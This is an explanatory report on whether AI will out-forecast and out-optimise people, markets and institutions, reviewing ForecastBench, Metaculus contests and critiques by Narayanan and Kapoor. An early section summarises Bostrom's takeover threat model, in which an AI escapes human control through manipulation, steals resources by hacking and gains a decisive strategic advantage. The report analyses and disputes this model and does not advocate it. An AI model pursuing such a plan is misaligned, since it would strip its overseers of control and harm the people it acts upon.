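# Will advanced AI out-predict and out-optimise people and institutions?

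## What is the claim, and what would make it true?

People forecast elections, wars and prices, and make plans based partly on those forecasts. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do both. Some writers hold that AI systems will become so much better than people, markets and governments at predicting events and choosing actions that the systems' owners, or the systems themselves, could steer society. Others hold that chance will keep AI from doing much better than skilled people, and that people who use AI themselves will keep up.

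Prediction here means stating how likely future events are, and it is judged by how well those statements match what happens. Optimisation means searching for the action, design or plan that scores highest on a stated goal, as a company does when it looks for the most profitable price. Influence is the ability to change what other people believe or do, through means such as argument, payment or threat. A person or institution can easily have one of these abilities without another. For example, a weather service can predict storms without being able to move them, and many influential politicians have been poor forecasters.

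The claim that better prediction and optimisation would end in control has five links:

1. Scaling, which means using more computation and data to train or run a model, keeps making AI systems better at prediction and optimisation.
2. The gains carry AI systems past the best individual people.
3. The gains carry them past institutions as well, such as markets, expert teams and firms.
4. The lead survives when those rivals use AI too.
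5. Whoever holds the lead can turn it into control over other people.

Someone who thinks each of the five links is 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, should put the whole chain at about 33 per cent (0.8⁵). The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how two people can agree about most of the evidence and still disagree about the conclusion. Even if a link fails, an AI system could do great damage, or give its owner great power, by being fast and cheap to run, without out-predicting anyone.

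### Bostrom's list of superpowers

The best-known early version of the argument is in *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Chapter 6 covers what a system far more intelligent than people could do if it sought control of the world. Bostrom thought IQ was useless for describing such a system's abilities, because nobody could say what a machine with an IQ of 6,455 could do. He instead listed strategically important tasks and called sufficient excellence at any of them a "superpower". The table follows the summary in *Superintelligence 8*, a guide for an online reading group on the book. The last column was added for this report and sorts the items by the terms above.

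| Superpower | Use to a system that seeks control | Mainly a matter of |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raising its own intelligence | Optimisation |
| Strategising | Reaching distant goals, overcoming opposition | Prediction and optimisation |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support | Influence |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure | Optimisation |
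| Technology research | Military force, surveillance, space transport | Optimisation |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the takeover | Optimisation |

In Bostrom's definition, a system has the superpower of technology research, economic productivity or intelligence amplification only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. For strategising, manipulation and hacking, he measures the system against the skill of its strategic rivals, the people it tries to influence and security experts, respectively. At most one agent at a time can hold any given superpower. An AI system that beat every individual forecaster would not yet have the superpower of strategising, because its strategic rivals include governments with staffs, allies and computers of their own. Bostrom calls a lead large enough to allow complete world domination a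 "decisive strategic advantage".

In a review quoted in the reading-group guide, the computer scientist Ernest Davis disputed Bostrom's step from intelligence to power. Bostrom had argued that a slightly larger set of mental faculties gave humans their dominant position on Earth. Davis answered that brains had grown far more in size and complexity before humans appeared, without bringing such dominance. He suggested that a supercomputer might surpass people in intelligence as an elephant surpasses a mouse, and still not dominate them.

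Barak and Edelman went through Bostrom's list in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. They argued that hacking, research and economic productivity are work for engineers, scientists and middle managers, and that AI systems could take over much of it without anyone putting them in charge. They doubted that manipulation scales with intelligence, since an adult's greater intelligence helps little in getting a bone away from a dog. They expected diminishing returns in strategising, because the world is too chaotic for very elaborate plans. They also cited Swedish army entrance tests, in which future chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and future doctors about 1.2, although the executives later earned three times as much. These results are decent evidence that human societies do not pick their leaders by test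 score. Because they cover only humans, they are weak evidence about a system far outside the human range.

### Yudkowsky's notion of efficiency

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, gave a more precise account of what it would mean to out-think people. In *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, he calls an agent "efficient" relative to you, within some domain, if it "never makes a real error that you can systematically predict in advance".

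For beliefs, this means that an observer cannot tell in which direction the agent's estimates are off. Suppose a machine estimates the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. The estimate will almost certainly be wrong. But if an observer had good grounds for thinking it 10 per cent too high, an efficient machine would have had access to the same grounds and would already have made the correction. In symbols, if the machine's estimate of a quantity X is m, the observer's best estimate after seeing m is also m:

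E[X | m, everything the observer knows] = m

Yudkowsky called this epistemic efficiency. The counterpart for action is instrumental efficiency, which means that the agent's plan serves the agent's own goals at least as well as any plan the observer can think of.

Short-term prices of heavily traded shares come close to epistemic efficiency. They can be badly wrong, and crashes happen, but anyone who claims to reliably predict 10 per cent moves over a month is almost surely mistaken. Yudkowsky's example of instrumental efficiency is a chess program facing an ordinary player. He writes in Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* that a player who sees the program make a strange move should conclude that it has found something the player missed, or that the player's preferred move was worse than it looked.

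A firm's mistakes can last for years even when investors see them, because investors may have no way to profit from correcting them. For example, a company's share price often jumps when it fires a chief executive whom many investors had long considered a mistake. The word "institutions" therefore covers competitors of very different strength, and an AI system could plan better than most firms but still fail to beat the market price of a heavily traded share.

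An efficient agent does at least as well as the observer but need not do better. Before a fair coin is tossed, a child who gives heads a 50 per cent chance is efficient relative to the whole of humanity. AI systems could likewise become efficient forecasters of elections without opening a capability gap, which is a lasting difference in performance on the same task between an AI system and a named human competitor. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala (2016) used research on human expertise to examine the separate question of how much more capable than people AI could become and how easily it could get there.

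One commenter on the Arbital entry objected that few arguments about superintelligence require a property as strong as efficiency, since a system can be valuable or dangerous while being smarter than people in only some respects. The reply was that enough raw cognitive power would very plausibly produce efficiency, though people often assume it where a weaker property would support their conclusion. The commenter seems right about danger in general. For the narrower claim about out-predicting everyone, efficiency is a useful minimum, because as long as people can see in advance which way a system errs, they can correct its forecasts and beat it.

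### How to score a forecast

The usual measure of forecasting skill is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over all questions, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who always forecasts 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens.

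A forecaster is calibrated if the events they call 80 per cent likely happen about 80 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability they give. Calibrated forecasts can still be of little use. Where it rains on three days in ten, someone who says "30 per cent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which days are more likely to be wet. The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and a failure to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

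Even a flawless forecaster rarely gets a Brier score of zero. If a forecaster gives each of many events a probability of 0.8, and 80% of them happen, the average score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. That 0.16 is irreducible error if nobody with the same information could have done better.

The human forecasts in these comparisons come from quite different sources. A superforecaster is someone whose past forecasts were among the most accurate in large forecasting tournaments. A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents for a one-dollar contract implies a probability of about 70 per cent. Metaculus is a platform that collects and combines its users' forecasts without such trading. Developers often run a language model inside a scaffold, which is software that has the model search for news, split a question into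 parts, combine several forecasts or use other tools. A scaffold can change how well the same model forecasts.

Brier scores are comparable only on the same questions. In the sports data discussed in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, prediction markets beat a constant forecast of 0.5 by only 0.04 points. Metaculus's professional forecasters beat it by 0.13 on mostly geopolitical questions. By those figures, a Brier score of 0.20 would narrowly beat the market in sports but fall far behind the professionals on Metaculus.

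### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

The most explicit denial that AI will pull ahead is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They argue that AI will transform society over decades, roughly as electricity did, and that people can and should stay in control of it. They later explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

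"AI as Normal Technology" makes the testable prediction that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, "particularly teams of humans and especially if augmented with simple automated tools". It makes the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The reason it gives in both cases is that irreducible error is high and people already perform close to the limit. The paper argues that chess is different because it depends on speed, and that few real-world cognitive tasks resemble it.

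Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is fairly narrow. The forecasting half covers geopolitics but not, for instance, demand for a product. The persuasion half depends on how much people stand to lose by complying. Narayanan and Kapoor discussed earlier tests in which models tried to persuade people to believe a claim or give up a £20 bonus to charity, and pointed out that people often give to charity anyway. Their prediction would be false if an AI system beat practised swindlers at emptying savings accounts, but not if it only changed voters' minds about tax policy.

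The Knight First Amendment Institute essay presents its prediction as the median outcome, without probabilities, and excludes military AI. It also says it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration in forecasting and limited patience in persuasion. That allowance could matter a lot, because calibration is part of what the Brier score measures and patience may be much of what makes a persuader effective. A defender of the prediction could dismiss many contrary results by setting aside every AI win that came from better calibration. The prediction also has no date and no numerical threshold for "meaningfully".

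Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to increase indefinitely, but they deny that AI will surpass trained people at these particular tasks. They also see no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects that this last claim is roughly true by construction, because any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the team of human and AI. The objection seems right about the general claim, since a person with access to the best system can always copy its answer. It does not apply to the forecasting prediction, which could turn out false because the humans in it get only "simple automated tools".

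The critic thinks events are already falsifying both predictions, and warns that a supposed limit on prediction may only be a limit on human ability. People had plateaued at about 40 per cent accuracy in predicting protein structure before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90. The example shows how badly one can misjudge the room for improvement, but unlike proteins, voters and governments sometimes change course in response to a published forecast.

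Control is a further step. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that power, the ability to modify one's environment, is what matters for society, and that people get their power more from technology than from their brains. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan told the writer Yascha Mounk that many bottlenecks stand between a rise in capability and its effects on the world. Much of his thesis could therefore still hold even if he lost the bet on forecasting.

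### Why the competitor needs a name

In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja gives a 60 per cent probability that, by the end of November 2026, AI systems will be meaningfully better at forecasting geopolitical events than most trained humans working without AI. The prediction would count as correct if AI systems either beat superforecasters working without AI or achieved a lower Brier score than well-regarded platforms, such as Metaculus or the prediction market Polymarket, on a representative set of questions.

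The deadline is an improvement, but the two results are different achievements. A superforecaster may work alone, while a platform pools the judgements of many people, some of whom may use AI, so an AI system could beat one without beating the other. If it beat only superforecasters working alone, Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that their claim was mainly about teams with tools.

The claim that AI beats humans at forecasting is incomplete unless it specifies who the AI is compared with and what information each side had. The comparison might be with a typical member of the public, a superforecaster, a team of superforecasters or a market price, and the result can depend on which is chosen. It can also depend on whether one side saw later news than the other. Claims about optimisation also need a specified comparison. A program that finds a better delivery route than a dispatcher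 with a map may still not beat a logistics firm that uses its own route-planning software.

Barak and Edelman argued that, for questions of control, AI should be compared with humans who already have AI help. Their thought experiment compares a firm that has a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers with a firm run entirely by AI systems. The AI-run firm might well employ the better forecaster, but the human-led firm can consult AI forecasters too. The remaining comparison is how well each firm chooses a strategy that nobody can evaluate until years later.

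## Do AI systems now forecast better than the best human forecasters?

By late 2026, the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best human forecasters on questions that have clear answers and resolve within a few months. No direct comparison with those forecasters has shown a clear AI lead. The main evidence comes from the ForecastBench benchmark and tournaments on Metaculus. Both use questions about events that have not happened yet, so nobody can look up the answers.

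Some earlier claims that AI had caught up with human forecasters were based on questions that had already been resolved. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, describes a system that got a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 past Metaculus questions, against 0.0952 for the human crowd (lower is better). The system beat the crowd only after Platt scaling, a statistical correction for over- or underconfidence, and the crowd's forecasts did not get the same correction. Without the correction, the system scored 0.0999. Its search results may also have included news articles from after the events, because Google sometimes misdates pages.

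### How ForecastBench works

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark designed never to run out of new questions. Its software collects questions from nine sources every night. Every two weeks, AI developers receive a set of 1,000 questions and have 24 hours to submit forecasts, which makes it impractical to have people write the forecasts.

"Dataset questions" come from public data series on topics such as armed conflict, the economy and share prices. Software fills in a template to ask, for example, whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10 per cent. Forecasters give a probability for each of eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

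"Market questions" come from Metaculus, Polymarket and two other platforms where people already forecast the same events. Forecasters give a single probability for each question. In the 2024 design, Karger and colleagues scored a forecast on an unresolved market question by its squared distance from the platform's crowd forecast the day before. A system that copied the crowd would therefore usually score well until the question resolved.

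Half of each AI set consists of combination questions, such as how likely it is that US shares will reach a record high and the US will also enter a recession. The human forecasters did not get these, because experts' time is expensive.

For the human comparison, superforecasters and members of the public answered 200 of the ordinary questions. The superforecasters did so only once, in July 2024, and were scored on their median forecast. On average, about eight of them answered each question, according to *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* by Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by professional superforecasters to governments, charities and businesses.

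AI systems now answer entirely different questions from those the superforecasters answered in 2024, and one set may be much easier than another. The leaderboard therefore adjusts Brier scores for difficulty. Suppose the superforecasters scored 0.10 on the old questions and an unchanged reference model scored 0.16. On a newer set, the same reference model scores 0.12 and a new AI system scores 0.06. The new system's raw score is much better than the superforecasters', but each beat the reference model by 0.06, so a simple adjustment would rate them as equal. The actual calculation is more elaborate, but it also assumes that a lead on one set of questions would carry over to another.

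Since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown the results as a "Brier Index", on which 50 per cent is the score for always answering 0.5 and 100 per cent is perfect foresight. The published figures fit this formula:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

The index ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score does.

### From a clear human lead to likely parity

In the first results, the superforecasters clearly beat the best of 17 language models (p < 0.001). The leading models of the time, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, did only about as well as the median forecast from members of the public. Karger and colleagues had given the models help, including news searches and, on market questions, the crowd's forecasts.

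The superforecasters still led in April 2026. On market questions, they scored 80.3 on the Brier Index and the nearest AI system scored 75.8. Good Judgment converted these to Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059, so the AI system's error was about 50 per cent larger. The gap was smaller on dataset questions, and AI systems closed it in May.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. It reported that entries from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were "statistically indistinguishable" from the superforecasters on the main leaderboard, which weights dataset and market questions equally. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The institute thought this significant because market questions often concern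 one-off events that take judgement to forecast. Dataset questions mostly reward looking up data and working out how often something has happened before.

A further 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard. That leaderboard covers only dataset questions, and entries can appear on it after about ten days, before many questions have resolved. Four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters there in March 2026, but three had dropped back below them by mid-April. The Forecasting Research Institute still expected many of the 17 to keep their lead on dataset questions, because it had found the early rankings fairly stable in its own checks.

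### Why "indistinguishable" does not mean equal

The institute tested each entry against the assumption that it was as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's two entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.14 means that if the entry and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in the direction tested, about 14 per cent of the time. Researchers usually reject the assumption of equality only when the p-value is below 0.05, and all four were well above that.

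A high p-value can mean that the two sides forecast equally well, or that there are too few questions to detect a difference. With only five questions, almost any sensible forecaster would be statistically indistinguishable from a superforecaster.

The p-values show roughly how uncertain the estimated gaps are. If the errors follow a bell curve, a one-sided p-value of 0.14 puts the estimated gap at about 1.1 standard errors, where a standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in the estimate. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true gaps that fit the data, extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, so it includes both no gap and a gap nearly three times as large as the one observed. Cassi's p-value of 0.41 implies an estimated gap of only about a quarter of a standard error. Parity is therefore a reasonable best guess for Cassi, although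 its interval also extends about two standard errors either side.

To show equality, the institute would have to decide in advance the largest gap that would not matter, perhaps one point on the Brier Index. It would then need enough resolved questions for the whole confidence interval for the gap to fit inside that margin.

The top entry's score on ForecastBench also probably overstates its skill a little, because the leader among hundreds of forecasters has usually been lucky as well as good. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August 2026, according to Dominus (2026) in *The Copier Line*. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote that the results fit parity better than they fit an AI lead, and warned that the rankings could shift as more questions resolve.

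### The dispute over the human baseline

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticised the July claim within weeks. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, since cheap AI forecasts of equal quality would undercut its main product. Still, the Forecasting Research Institute concedes some of the facts behind Good Judgment's objections.

Good Judgment objected that the comparison used human forecasts from 2024 instead of a live competitor. The institute also acknowledges that its statistical extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time. Unaided human skill has probably changed little in two years, so the age of the forecasts matters mainly because the difficulty adjustment has to account for a growing gap between old and new questions. A new round with superforecasters would largely fix this. The institute announced one for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published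 results by early December.

Good Judgment also objected that the superforecasters worked largely alone, under time pressure and with little chance to update their forecasts. It cited randomised trials in which teams consistently beat individuals. Its own basic service uses at least 16 superforecasters per question, who can revise their forecasts as news comes in. The objection fairly describes what ForecastBench leaves out, but the human score is the median forecast of about eight people, which is usually more accurate than most of the eight.

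A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* complained, conversely, that comparing a single language model with the median of a crowd was unfair to the model. Cassi's system partly answers this complaint because it combines several models. The lack of updating is also not entirely one-sided, because AI developers submit their forecasts by a fixed date too. The human forecasters did lose the benefit of discussion, and nobody knows how much discussion would have improved their scores on these questions.

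Good Judgment's objection to the choice of questions is harder to answer. Some market questions are close to dataset questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. All the market questions have yes-or-no answers, whereas most of the company's clients want a range of possible outcomes with reasons. Developers now know where the dataset questions come from and can tune their systems to them, while the superforecasters of 2024 answered them without such preparation. Parity on ForecastBench is therefore weak evidence that AI systems would match superforecasters in an unfamiliar diplomatic crisis with little data. But Good Judgment has little public evidence that humans would do better in such a case. It says that language models have not matched superforecasters in its client work, but admits that this is a small sample.

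Good Judgment's last main complaint is that AI systems can copy market forecasts. When the benchmark's organisers gave GPT-4.5 these forecasts, its answers had a correlation of 0.994 with them, and on 26 of 122 questions it repeated the market's figure. Good Judgment suspects that other entrants look up live prices, though it has not shown that the leading ones do. A system that copies an accurate price is still useful, but its score is weak evidence of its own judgement. Dominus found that no system had clearly passed the separate test of improving on the market price.

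### Metaculus's contests between bots and professionals

Metaculus runs a more direct comparison, in which people and AI systems answer the same questions at nearly the same time. The people are ten "Pro Forecasters", whom Metaculus picks for their excellent records on the platform and clear explanations of their reasoning. The AI systems are bots that outside developers enter for prize money and some that Metaculus runs.

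Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers the season from January to April 2026, in which the Pros had three days for each question and could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in comments. The bots forecast during the last 90 minutes of those three days and could not see what the Pros had written. The bots were scored on 297 questions, and the Pros answered 99 of them.

Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their scores on the other 198 questions. A bot could not get into the team through lucky answers on the questions used for the comparison, so this design avoids the selection problem on ForecastBench. Metaculus then combined each side's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and compared the two teams by a head-to-head score. If the event happens, the score is:

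100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability)

A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. For example, if the bots had forecast 60 per cent and the Pros 66 per cent, the bots would score about −9.5.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
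| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 (estimated from the p-value) |

In the second quarter of 2025, the Pros' lead over the bots was far too large to put down to chance (Metaculus gave a p-value of 0.00001). The bots typically gave what actually happened a probability about 18 per cent lower than the Pros did (for instance, 41 per cent where the Pros said 50). By spring 2026 the difference was about 1 per cent. The spring results, which Metaculus published in September, do not fit Good Judgment's statement in July 2026 that Metaculus's Pros had led "by a large margin" in every contest.

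*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the latest available, reported that the Pros beat the bots by 0.26 points per question (two-sided p = 0.935). The estimated interval is consistent with a true lead of about six points for either team. The change since spring could also easily be due to chance (p = 0.784), so these two seasons do not show that the bots are still catching up.

The Pros kept more of an edge as individuals. In spring, nine of the ten Pros ranked above every bot. By summer only four did, though Pros still held six of the top ten places. As a team, the bots came close to the Pros, possibly because their different mistakes partly cancel out in a small team. This works only if the bots are good; a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

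In spring, the Pros outscored the bot team on 64 per cent of questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots did better than the Pros on questions that asked for a number and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. Metaculus cautioned against relying on these comparisons by question type because each rests on few questions.

These contests avoid much of what Good Judgment criticised in ForecastBench, because the human forecasts are fresh, both sides get the same questions, and the Pros can talk to one another. But every question resolves within months, and ten Pros are a small sample of the world's best forecasters. The contests are good evidence that AI teams have nearly or fully caught up on short-term questions. They also compare the AI systems with a team of people, the harder comparison in Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction.

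### What the Metaculus Cup shows

The Metaculus Cup is a separate, open contest in which hundreds of people and bots forecast the same events over about four months. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won it for the first time. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AI systems came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak from a cruise ship.

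Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot and estimates that he spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. His win could mean that a skilled amateur can now build a top forecaster cheaply, or that luck decides the order among several good systems. Metaculus's spring tournament gives some support to the second explanation, because its top ten bots, seven of them built by hobbyists, scored too closely to tell which was best.

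Anyone can enter the Cup, so its human competitors are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* nevertheless cites it, together with ForecastBench, to support the claim that AI now equals or beats top human performance. In Wilson's individual ranking for the same summer, where the human competitors were hand-picked professionals, people took the first four places.

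The scoring may also favour machines. The most points go to whoever is closest to the right answer for longest, so it helps to revise forecasts promptly throughout the season. A bot can check the news on every question each day, which most human entrants don't have time to do. This is useful to anyone who needs up-to-date forecasts, but it doesn't mean that bots judge the same evidence better than people do.

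Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI start-up Preseen, compared such results to exhibition matches. The forecaster wrote a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions, but now thinks they are close. Preseen's system came third in the previous Cup, in spring, so September's result was not a complete surprise.

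### How AI forecasters work

Most AI forecasters use the same language models as ordinary chatbots. The scaffold around the model takes it through a long research process, as Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, explains, which makes it slower and more expensive than a normal chat. Cassi's system works in roughly these steps:

1. It splits the question into smaller ones and writes search queries for them.
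2. It retrieves recent material and discards what is old or irrelevant.
3. Several language models each make a forecast.
4. Another model examines their reasoning and produces the final probability.

Metaculus's own bots are much simpler. Each one searches the news, runs a prompt of about 30 lines five times, and submits a combination of the answers. The prompt has the model write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each possible outcome. It also includes advice to give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly.

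The best of Metaculus's bots, which take this simple approach, came second out of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 but only 18th out of 173 in spring 2026. Metaculus concluded that newer models make better use of elaborate scaffolds. In all eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much the model reasoned before answering, the one that reasoned more won. Changing the search provider made no clear difference.

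Much of the advantage over people comes from the amount of material a machine can read. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. Telling the Future estimates that a language model can do in half an hour what would take its author a week.

The speed also changes the method. A human forecaster with limited time often has to rely on a hunch about how such things usually go. A machine can look up the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened, for almost every part of the question. The same author had expected the models' poorer judgement to hold them back. He now thinks that human forecasters often use judgement in place of analysis they have no time to do, and that a machine that does the analysis therefore needs less judgement.

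Developers can also test a system repeatedly on past questions, giving it only information from before the event. They see how a different instruction or an extra data source would have changed the forecast, and keep what works. People cannot be retested this way on an election whose result they already know. However, if the model learned the outcome in training, or sees an article published after the event, a useless change can look like an improvement.

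AI forecasts are far cheaper and faster than human ones, even if they are no more accurate. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times, while the start-up FutureSearch offers one for a few dollars in ten minutes. A government or company could ask thousands of questions that it would not have paid people to answer.

The systems still make some basic mistakes. They fail to read certain web pages, are sometimes overconfident, and occasionally misapply the rules of probability. They also seem weaker on conditional questions, such as how a change in policing would affect crime. The Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions around late 2025 and found that AI systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten a year later still thought the systems were behind top superforecasters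 on conditional questions. This weakness matters for the argument about control, because anyone who wants to steer events needs to know what would happen under each choice.

AI forecasts over several years remain almost untested. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an advantage in forecasting that far ahead. Competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough to check this, and the ten-year questions on ForecastBench will not resolve until the mid-2030s.

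## Do AI systems forecast better than markets and expert institutions?

The best AI systems now forecast about as accurately as some prediction markets, but they have not reliably beaten the busiest ones. In the largest test on actively traded markets, the market price was more accurate than the AI forecasts. Results against expert institutions differ by field. Machine-learned models are now more accurate than the leading physics-based weather forecasts, but older versions of ChatGPT forecast inflation far less accurately than a Federal Reserve bank's model.

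### Why a price is hard to beat

A trader who thinks a contract is too cheap can profit by buying it, which pushes up the price. The price therefore combines what many people know, giving most weight to those who bet most. It also responds quickly to news. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a market on whether the Grok 4 language model would come out before the end of 2025. When Elon Musk announced in late June that the release was days away, the implied probability jumped to between 95 and 99 per cent.

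To beat the price, a forecaster has to be right where the traders are wrong. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, work through the mathematics for the Brier score. If an event's true chance, given the available information, is q, then someone who forecasts p can expect a score of:

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term is the irreducible error, which is the same for everyone. If the market price is b, the forecaster's expected edge over the market is therefore:

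(b − q)² − (p − q)²

If market prices are typically 5 percentage points away from the true probability, even a forecaster who knew every true probability would improve on the market's Brier score by only 0.0025 (0.05²). Improving on it by 0.02 is possible only if prices are typically off by at least 14 points.

Small edges are also hard to tell from luck. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that a test needs about 350 resolved questions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an edge of 0.02, and about four times as many for an edge of 0.01.

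### The copying problem

A forecaster who can see an accurate market price can score well just by repeating it. ForecastBench shows entrants the price with each market question, and its organisers run their own models on the same questions with and without the price. Dominus found that these models scored 51.5 on the Brier Index without the price, barely above the 50 they would have scored by always answering 0.5. With the price they scored 68.1. They would have scored about 70.9 by submitting the price unchanged, so their changes to it made the forecasts worse.

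Alur and colleagues also noticed that the best model overall in ForecastBench's original results was less accurate on the market questions than the market price given in its prompt. The model had a Brier score of 0.109, compared with 0.096 for the price (lower is better).

Dominus then tested which entries had forecast better than the market. Dominus is a pseudonym and the analysis is not peer reviewed, but the data and code are public. The analysis covers the 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions by 11 August 2026. For each entry, Dominus calculated the average gap between its Brier score and the market's, then resampled the questions 2,000 times to estimate how much that gap could vary by chance.

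Of the 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. About 90 entries had a gap that could plausibly have been zero. If none of the 90 had any real edge, chance would still put about two of them clearly ahead of the market, and two were ahead:

| Forecaster | Improvement on the market's Brier score | 95% confidence interval | Uncorrected p-value |
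|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi AI | 0.0220 | 0.0055 to 0.0403 | 0.004 |
| Superforecasters' median | 0.0173 | 0.0016 to 0.0354 | 0.017 |

Dominus thinks it is fair to read these two results without the correction, because the Forecasting Research Institute and Good Judgment had singled them out weeks earlier. That is a good argument in the superforecasters' case, since they have been the benchmark's human comparison since 2024, but a weaker one in Cassi's, because the institute singled out its system for a high score on what must be largely the same questions.

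Both edges are also surprisingly large. By the formula above, an edge of 0.022 requires prices that are typically off by about 15 points or more, yet half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within 5 points of 0 or 100. Luck may explain part of this, since the superforecasters' result is based on only 57 questions. The prices may also be inaccurate, because some of these "market" questions come from Metaculus, which has no trading, and others from Manifold, where people trade with play money.

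Entrants saw the market price from ten days before their forecasts were due but were scored against the price on the due date, so Dominus isn't quite right to describe the 442 entries as worse than the price they were shown. On questions where both prices are known, the newer one had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. An entrant that copied the older price would therefore appear to lose to the market by about 0.008, and some of the 442 may have done little worse than that. For the same reason, the results for Cassi and the superforecasters are more impressive if they had only the older price.

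The Forecasting Research Institute told Dominus that it uses the newer price because entrants have search tools. Outsiders do not know which entrants looked up that price. One of the top 30 entries was within half a percentage point of a market price on 67 per cent of its forecasts. This looks like copying, but a good independent forecaster would also often agree with a price already close to 0 or 100.

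The analysis also shows that Brier Index scores from different months are not comparable. The superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts hadn't changed. It fell because the index depends on the average difficulty of all the market questions, and newer questions had proved harder for the markets. Cassi's August score of 76.6 therefore put it ahead of the superforecasters, though it was below their April score.

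### Tests on busy markets

The AIA Forecaster comes from a research group at the hedge fund Bridgewater. Ten copies of a language model research a question separately, and another model searches for evidence to resolve differences between their forecasts. A statistical correction then moves the result away from 50 per cent, because language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50 per cent.

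Alur and colleagues tested the system on 322 prediction markets about politics, economics and technology that closed in April and May 2025. They left out markets that had been open for less than a week or had little trading. They had the system forecast each market as of five dates, which made 1,610 questions. The table compares the Brier scores (lower is better) with those from two smaller tests.

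| Questions | Market price | AIA Forecaster | Weighted average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76 market questions from ForecastBench | 0.097 | 0.075 | 0.079 |
| 1,610 questions from 322 busy markets | 0.111 | 0.126 | 0.106 |
| 64 markets still open when it forecast | 0.111 | 0.100 | – |

Bridgewater's system beat the market price on ForecastBench's questions but lost to it on heavily traded markets. Beating the "market" on ForecastBench is therefore weak evidence that AI can beat prices backed by a lot of money. The loss is more believable because Bridgewater would presumably have preferred a win.

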